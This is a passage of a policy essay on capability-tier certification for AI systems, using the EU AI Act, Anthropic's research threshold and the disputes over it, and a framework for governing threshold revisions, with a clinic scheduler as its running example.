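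Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with laws that mostly require companies to assess and disclose their own risks, including parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, go on the market. This assessment establishes whether a system meets legal requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For many of these uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The resulting statement of compliance does not grade the system by the kinds of problem it can handle.

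A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But for systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A tier certificate could similarly list changes that need no retest, such as new wording for the clinic's reminder messages.

### Anthropic's research threshold

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, reaching a capability level has consequences. The July version has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic will consider met if it determines that either of two conditions holds:

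- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they otherwise would and twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

Models that replaced all the researchers would have to decide what to study, so the replacement condition includes problems at the vague end of the scale. The speed condition measures how fast the field progresses, whatever kinds of problem the models can solve.

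For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. Earlier versions of the policy went further and committed the company to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, so a company can change what it must do when a model reaches a level the company itself has set.

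Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is already disputed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the speed condition. Cotra, who works at METR but speaks for herself, thinks the company already meets it. She relies on a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before.

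Her reading is plausible, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, not the earlier year. Doubling the earlier year's pace would more than satisfy the condition if AI had already sped up research by then, but might not be enough if that year was slower than the baseline. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

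Anthropic has also had trouble applying its own thresholds. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). A tier 4 certificate would probably require similarly subjective assessments.

### Who may revise the levels

A small change in wording can change a threshold substantially. Until Anthropic clarified its definition in April 2026, its threshold could mean either that AI doubled the pace of progress in capabilities or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress. In Cotra's rough model, AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to sustain a doubling of overall progress, partly because experiments also need computing power. A reader who took the threshold to mean doubled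 productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach it much earlier.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a framework for judging claims that AI has reached general intelligence. Two parts of it also apply to tiers. The first tests whether a rule keeps its meaning over time. The threshold should be set before anyone knows the results, revisions should be recorded and apply only to later results, and people should still be able to interpret earlier results. The second is an audit of who wrote the rule, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

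Anthropic's policy only partly meets this test. The company publishes numbered versions, explains its changes, and plans for outside reviewers to examine its risk reports. But it also writes the threshold, decides whether its models have reached it, and can revise it. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a stake in the result as proof of bad faith. A company may well know most about its own models, but a certificate for strangers still needs someone else to decide whether they have reached the threshold.

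The framework treats a change in a test as a separate problem from bad governance. Its example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks whose developers openly replaced the first version with a harder one. They handled the revision well, but scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Tiers will need similar revisions as systems improve. Suppose the scheme owner raises the tier 2 cut-off from 80% to 90%. The clinic's scheduler, with an interval of 85–93%, would no longer qualify, even though it had not changed. The specimen therefore names the edition of the standard.

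A sensible scheme for tiers would announce each new edition in advance, let existing certificates run until they expire, and test some systems under both the old and new editions so that readers can compare them. Decisions about the tiers also need people besides vendors. The 2012 rules for certifying people require schemes to represent everyone significantly concerned, with no interest dominating, whereas the product rules leave open how schemes are developed. Applying the 2012 requirement to the clinic would give patients and receptionists a say.

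Aguilera Briones's framework is untested. One author chose the definitions, scored them and demonstrated the method, and no one has yet shown that other people would reach the same scores. The framework's questions about revision are useful even if its scores turn out to be unreliable.

### Short labels and their misuse

Buyers and regulators have good reasons to want a tier. A clinic manager comparing a dozen schedulers won't read twelve test reports, and a rule that refers to a published tier is easier to enforce than one that requires "adequate" performance. A tier could also help a buyer who needs help with vague requests see that a high score on fixed schedules isn't enough.

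But people will tend to read a short label as describing the whole system. Suppose a health authority requires every hospital system to hold tier 2. The clinic's scheduler would qualify, and a hospital might then use it to manage drug stocks, a task it was never tested on. The authority could prevent this by naming the task as well as the tier in its requirement. Vendors should have to name both in their advertising, much as certified people agree to make claims only within the scope of their certification.

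Reading a tier as proof of safety would be worse, because greater capability can make a system more dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy, reaching a higher level is a reason for more safeguards, though it would look like a recommendation in a sales brochure. A system that can turn a vague instruction into a plan and carry it out is more useful than the clinic's scheduler, but it can also do more damage if it misunderstands the instruction or someone gives it a harmful one.

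A clinic can use a tier to draw up a shortlist, as long as the task is listed beside it. For example, "Tier 2 for clinic scheduling, 180 of 200 test weeks passed" is still short, and it is much harder to mistake for a general endorsement than "tier 2" alone. Before buying, the clinic needs the full certificate and separate evidence on safety.
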